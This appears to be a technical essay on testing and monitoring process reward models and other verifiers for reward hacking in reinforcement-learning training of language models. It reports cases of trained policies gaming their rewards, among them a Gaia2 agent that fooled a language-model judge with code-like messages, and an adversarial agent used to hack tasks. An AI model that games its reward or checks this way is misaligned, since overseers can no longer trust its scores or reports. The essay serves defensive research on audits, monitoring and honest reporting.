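*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from training experiments. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which an agent carries out tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as updating contacts or booking a taxi. Its verifier compares each of the agent's state-changing actions with a list of correct actions. It requires an exact match for details such as an email's ID and uses a language model to judge free text. This makes it closer to a step-level verifier than an answer check is, but it is not a PRM.

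When trained with the verifier as its reward, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks. One such task asks which city most of the user's friends live in. The only action that counts is the final message to the user, so the reward depends almost entirely on the language-model judge. The agent began to fill this message with increasingly complicated strings that looked like code. In the published example, the judge accepted a message that contained conditions and loops for finding the most common contact in a calendar but never named the contact. Adding a general check on the style of the message stopped the exploit, and follow-up experiments showed no further hacking.

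Tasks that need several actions give the agent less room to use the exploit, because the exact checks still apply to the other actions. A probe run only on those tasks could easily have missed it.

Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier without training against it. They altered correct sequences of actions in known ways and checked that the verdict changed when it should, but they note that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors". On 450 attempts that people had labelled, 99% of those the verifier accepted were correct. Froger and colleagues don't say whether this figure applies to the version that the agent exploited, so it isn't clear evidence that a verifier can score well on a test and then fail in training. The 450 attempts also came from running various models on the benchmark, so high precision on them is weak evidence of how the verifier would handle messages that an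 agent writes only after training against the judge.

The table sets out how each change affects a PASS and keeps the evidence from PRMs apart from the rest.

| What changes | Effect on a PASS | Test that would detect it | Evidence from PRMs | Evidence from other verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems become harder or the subject changes | Too favourable if the probe's problems were easier for the verifier | Repeat the probe on a sample of the live problems | More exploits under the minimum, all small (Shihab and Afrin) | Twice the error rate in a second subject (Mahmoud and colleagues) |
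| The live problems leave more to learn | Too favourable, because the policy barely changed in the probe | Train on the reference reward and record the spread of scores within groups | None | 85 of 150 updates skipped (Arunkumar and colleagues) |
| The policy is more capable | Too favourable if the probe used a weaker policy | Probe the live policy, and again from later checkpoints | Different results with three policies (Gadetsky and colleagues) | Damage only after a better start (Arunkumar and colleagues) |
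| Training lasts longer | Too favourable | Continue until the proxy reward is as high as the live run will take it | Hacking at step 270 (Cheng and colleagues) | Reference reward peaks, then falls (Gao, Schulman and Hilton; Mahmoud and colleagues) |
| The mix of prompts changes | Can go either way | Count how many of the live prompts each exploit works on | None | Shared errors spread and isolated ones fade in a tiny model (Li, Pandey and Chen) |
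| The kind of pressure changes | Can go either way | Use the live training algorithm and reward formula | Token search failed where GRPO succeeded (Tiwari and colleagues) | Best-of-N and reinforcement learning differ at equal KL divergence (Gao, Schulman and Hilton) |
| New task types rely on fewer checks | Too favourable if the probe left them out | Read high-scoring outputs from every task type during training | None | Code-like messages fooled the judge on search tasks (Froger and colleagues) |

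## What evidence would support live use, and how should a PASS be reported?

One probe cannot adequately represent a live run because the two differ in too many ways. But a developer can gather evidence in stages, each closer to the live run, and keep checking after training starts. How much evidence is enough depends partly on whether a safer reward is available. Developers disagree about how often a PRM is worth the risk.

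### The case against PRMs as rewards, and the case for them

The best-known decision against PRMs is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model. For maths, code and logic, DeepSeek rewarded correct answers, passed test cases and proper formatting, and used no learned reward model. It gives three reasons for dropping PRMs:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
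- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it costs compute and complicates the pipeline.

DeepSeek's claim that PRMs "inevitably" lead to reward hacking goes further than the evidence. It cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who studied reward models that score whole answers. The hacking that DeepSeek documents from its own training involved a model that scored helpfulness, not a PRM. The reward rose while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming problems, and DeepSeek responded by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates. DeepSeek also says that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers, and that its own failure with them doesn't show they can't work.

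The case for PRMs is strongest where no program can check the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's choice largely to maths and code being checkable, and says that outcome rewards may not be enough for subjective tasks. Proofs are also difficult, because a correct final line doesn't make a proof valid. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek itself trained a proof writer against a language-model verifier. It used "meta-verification" to reduce the number of faults the verifier invents, and alternated between improving the verifier and improving the writer. The repeated retraining is probably the more important protection against hacking, because a policy exploits faults that the verifier misses, while invented faults mostly lower the scores of good proofs.

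Developers also use step rewards to train agents, which act over many steps. *ABSeeker* (2026) trains search agents in two stages. It first fine-tunes the agent on a fixed collection of trajectories, giving a step with reward $r$ the weight

$$w(r) = \sigma(\alpha(r - \beta))$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a neutral reward and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weight changes. This limits how far an exploit can spread. If 1% of the steps contain an exploit with a weight of 0.88, and the average weight is 0.5, the exploit makes up about 1.8% of the weighted data. The second stage is step-level reinforcement learning, in which the agent writes new trajectories and that limit disappears.

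*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trains agents with process rewards that it describes as verifiable. After 80 updates, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 70.0% to 74.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repairs, and from 45.6% to 53.6% on a test of command-line work. These gains on outside benchmarks are good evidence that the reward was useful for those 80 updates. But the run was short, and the policy trained with PURE did not begin hacking until step 270.

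If a reliable answer check exists, it is the safer default, and using a PRM is justified only if it improves on the check. *VeriGate* uses the PRM only when the answer check gives no signal. If no answer check exists, a PRM offers more benefit, but a probe is harder to run because the reference reward is weaker.

### Four stages of evidence

According to DeepSeek's figures, training its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, took 10,400 updates on 512 outputs each, or 5.3 million outputs in total. This used 101,000 GPU-hours, worth about $202,000. The table compares the estimated cost of each stage with that of a live run of this size, excluding the cost of running the PRM.

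| Stage | What it adds | Rough cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static audit | Finds broken score readers and known exploits | Scoring 5,000 traces, 0.1% of the live run's outputs | Exploits that the tester didn't think of |
| Closed-loop probes on four datasets, with two policies and three seeds | Finds exploits that a policy can reach, and shows whether they depend on the problems or the policy | 24 short runs, about 8% of the live run | The live policy, prompts and settings |
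| Pilot with the live configuration | Tests the actual combination of policy, prompts, PRM and training code | 1,000 updates, about 10% of the live run | Exploits that appear later |
| Monitored live run | Covers the full length of training | Reference scores for about 10,000 outputs | Errors that the reference shares with the PRM |

The 8% estimate assumes 300 updates per run, policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a cost proportional to the number of parameters in use (37 billion for DeepSeek's model). The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

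A static audit should begin with the simplest cases, by having the PRM score a complete correct solution and an empty reply to every problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an equivalent check that the AI company Reflection used in training Beam, its model for coding and agent work. For each command-line task, a script containing the reference solution had to earn full reward in all five attempts, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five.

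Reflection also gave an adversarial agent a list of known reward hacks and had it try to earn full reward with wrong or incomplete solutions. Reflection then removed every task the agent hacked. Removing tasks works when the fault is in one task's tests, but it can't fix a fault in a PRM that affects every problem, such as giving a high score to an empty reply.

For the closed-loop probes, both policies must be strong enough to learn. DeepSeek first tried models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The control run on the answer check would reveal this problem.

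The pilot should copy everything from the live run, including the drift penalty, the aggregation rule and the mix of prompts. DeepSeek tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model before moving to 660 billion. That test was useful, but the policy model changed, so this scheme counts it as a closed-loop probe, not a pilot. If a pilot gets a PASS, the developer can continue from the pilot's last checkpoint, so the 10% is wasted only if the pilot fails.

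### Datasets that differ

A second dataset helps only if it can expose something the first one missed. Suppose we keep the earlier 60% belief and 5% false-alarm rate, and the probe on one dataset catches half of all exploitable verifiers. Suppose also that an exploitable verifier that passes on the first dataset passes on a similar one 90% of the time and on a very different one 50% of the time.

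| Evidence | Probability that the verifier is exploitable |
|---|---|
| PASS on one dataset | 44% |
| PASS on two similar datasets | 43% |
| PASS on two different datasets | 29% |

These rates are invented, but they show why a PASS on three sets of school maths problems may be worth little more than a PASS on one. A better selection varies the difficulty, the subject and the form of the answer:

| Dataset | Solved before training | Form of answer | Weakness it could expose |
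|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 70% | A whole number | Padding, which has most effect on short solutions |
| Competition maths | 25% | An algebraic expression | Fluent derivations with a hidden error |
| Physics and chemistry | 45% | A quantity with units | False factual claims that the PRM can't check |
| Short proofs | 35% | A written argument | Stopping early or skipping the hard step |

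Different forms of answer cause different problems for the reference reward. Reflection found that language-model judges were inconsistent when the reference answer was 3.5 m/s and the model gave 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s, so it rewrote such questions to state the precision and units. It also removed questions with guessable answers, such as yes/no questions, questions about the rank of a matrix, and problems whose answer is 0, 1 or π. The same filter helps a probe, because bad reasoning often passes the answer check when the answer is easy to guess.

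During training, Reflection also filtered out tasks on which it had seen a successful hack. This makes sense for a training set, but applying the same filter to a probe would remove the problems most likely to produce a FAIL.

The tester should also look for overlap between datasets, and between the probe and the PRM's training data. Reflection splits each text into all its runs of seven characters and calculates what share of the distinct runs two texts have in common:

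$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It treats two training samples as duplicates at 0.95, and lowers the limit to 0.80 when one of them comes from an evaluation. The measure misses paraphrases and translations, so a low overlap doesn't prove that two datasets test different things. Running the static audit on both to see whether the same exploits work is more informative.

### Monitoring the live run

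The robotics survey *No Free Checker* distinguishes between ranking, where a verifier only needs good average accuracy, and training, where it must have "no exploitable region". No probe can establish that a verifier has no such region, so the developer has to keep measuring during the training run.

The survey proposes scoring the outputs twice. At each checkpoint, the developer takes outputs that the training verifier accepted, gives them to a panel of verifiers that the policy never trains on, and records what share the panel rejects. The survey also suggests reporting how much of the reward gain the panel confirms:

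$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

A value of 1 means the panel confirms the whole gain, and a negative value means the panel's score fell while the reward rose. The ratio is unstable when the proxy has barely changed, so the developer should report both gains alongside it. This proposal has not yet been tested on robots, but Mahmoud and colleagues used a similar panel for rubric rewards.

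The table below shows how this might look for a PRM, using invented numbers. The last two columns assume that the panel would also reject every trace the PRM rejects. In practice, the panel should also score a random sample of the rejected traces.

| Update | PRM accepts | Panel rejects, of those | Both accept | Transfer since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 10% | 40.5% | |
| 100 | 58% | 11% | 51.6% | 0.85 |
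| 200 | 66% | 15% | 56.1% | 0.74 |
| 300 | 74% | 27% | 54.0% | 0.47 |

The PRM's acceptance rate rises throughout, but the share that both accept peaks at update 200.

The developer should set the stopping rule in advance, including how often to measure, what result pauses the run and what happens next. For example, the developer could score 400 accepted traces every 400 updates, and pause if the panel's rejection rate is 10 percentage points above its starting value. A rise from 10% to 20% is four standard errors with 400 traces per sample, but only 1.4 with 50, which is too little to separate from noise.

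Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A run as long as DeepSeek's would have 26 checks. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 74%. Requiring a second, fresh sample to confirm each alarm cuts this to about 6%. If the second sample also exceeds the limit, the developer returns to the last checkpoint below it and reads the outputs.

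Even a sample of 400 can easily miss a rare exploit, so the developer should also read a targeted sample, such as the highest-scoring wrong answers and traces of unusual length. The developer should exclude this targeted sample when estimating the rate.

Some convenient measures are misleading. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, tracks a reward model's score on new prompts every five updates. The same reward model seems to supply the training reward. If so, the score shows whether the gain carries over to new prompts, but not whether the responses improved. The KL divergence in a training log can also mislead. DeepSeek replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates, which reset the logged value to zero each time. A developer who wants the distance from the starting policy has to calculate it separately.

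Reflection uses several layers of checks on Beam. The reward for Beam's coding tasks comes from tests, not a PRM, but most of these checks would also apply to a PRM.

- Before training, static reviews and agents look for tasks whose tests are too weak or whose instructions are ambiguous.
- A separate environment runs the tests, so that the policy can't tamper with them.
- A language-model judge looks for reward hacking in solutions that pass the tests. If it finds any, the solution gets no credit for correctness but still pays the penalty for its length.
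- Reflection updates the judge's instructions during the run as new hacks appear.
- Reflection monitors the model's written reasoning for signs of an intention to hack, but doesn't train on the result directly.
- Benchmarks whose tasks are excluded from training track the model's ability throughout.

The judge's verdicts reduce the reward for hacking, so the policy is now training against the judge as well. If the judge flags fewer outputs over time, hacking could be rarer or just harder to detect. The held-out benchmarks and the written reasoning are better evidence because they don't affect the reward. Updating the judge also makes early and late counts hard to compare, unless the developer rescores saved outputs from the whole run with the final version.

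### Errors that the panel shares

Like the judges who worked from one rubric, the members of a panel can miss the same errors as each other and the PRM if they share training labels, a base model or an answer key. They may also be given too little information. Reflection's judge received only the final code change during the main training run, so it couldn't detect a problem that was visible only in how the model had produced that change.

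A panel that shares a PRM's blind spots can miss most of its errors. Suppose 30% of the traces that a PRM accepts are wrong, and the panel normally catches 80% of these errors. It would then reject 24% of the accepted traces. If the panel shares the blind spot behind half of the errors, it rejects only 12%, well below the true error rate of 30%.

To find errors that the PRM and the panel share, the developer needs to have traces that both accepted reviewed by people, or by an exact checker where one exists. If reviewers find no errors in 100 randomly chosen traces, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3%. The review should use outputs from the trained policy, since a judge's accuracy can change with its input. *No Free Checker* describes a robot verifier whose accuracy differed by eight points between real and computer-generated video of the same tasks.

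### When to repeat the probe

A change to any part of the tested configuration calls for new evidence. How far back to go depends on the change:

| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| New PRM weights, prompt format or score reader | Static audit |
| New aggregation rule | Static audit, using stored step scores, then the closed-loop probes |
| New or much stronger policy | Closed-loop probes |
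| New prompts or a new mix of prompts | Pilot, after a static audit on the new prompts |

Such changes are common within a single run. Reflection changed Beam's training mixture five times and added a harder set of software tasks when the run was 83% complete. A pilot on the first mixture would not have covered those tasks. Alternating updates, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, repeatedly replace the verifier, and each new version needs at least the static audit. A developer who can't repeat the later stages for every version should say which version last went through them.

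### Two reports of the same PASS

The following statements describe one invented result. StepCheck-7B is a PRM, and the developer ran the probe three times. This is the overclaiming version:

> StepCheck-7B is robust to reward hacking. In tests on 2,000 competition problems, a policy trained against it found no exploits. Developers can safely use it as a reward.

The probe doesn't support any of these sentences. Robustness and safety go far beyond one dataset and one policy. Even "found no exploits" is wrong, because a PASS means only that the gap stayed below a threshold, and a few accepted traces may still have been exploits. This version is accurate:

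> StepCheck-7B v1.2 got a PASS on CompMath-2000, a set of 2,000 held-out competition problems with short numerical answers. We trained BasePolicy-7B v3 on the PRM's minimum step score, using GRPO for 300 updates of 512 traces, with three random seeds. The share of traces scoring above 0.5 rose by 0.25, 0.22 and 0.27. The share with correct answers rose by 0.22, 0.21 and 0.22. The gaps between the two increases were 0.03, 0.01 and 0.05, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.04. We had set the threshold for this gap at 0.10 before the first run. With the same budget, the policy exploited a common planted flaw in three of three control runs and a rare one in one of three. We ran no other probes on this version. We did not test other aggregation rules, subjects, answer formats or policies, or runs longer than 300 updates. We also did not check whether correct answers had sound reasoning.

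A reader can work out from the second statement that each run produced 153,600 traces, about 3% of the output of a run like DeepSeek's. The control results suggest that the probe would often miss a rare exploit, and three clean runs leave an upper limit of 63% on the chance of hacking in the next one. The result is a reasonable basis for moving on to other datasets, but not for a full live run.

People will quote the verdict without the paragraph that explains it, so the label should include the main conditions, as in "PASS (competition maths, minimum score, 7B policy, 300 updates, gap below 0.10)". The developer should also publish the traces with their step scores and answer checks, so that others can apply a stricter threshold, try a different cutoff, or read the high-scoring wrong answers.
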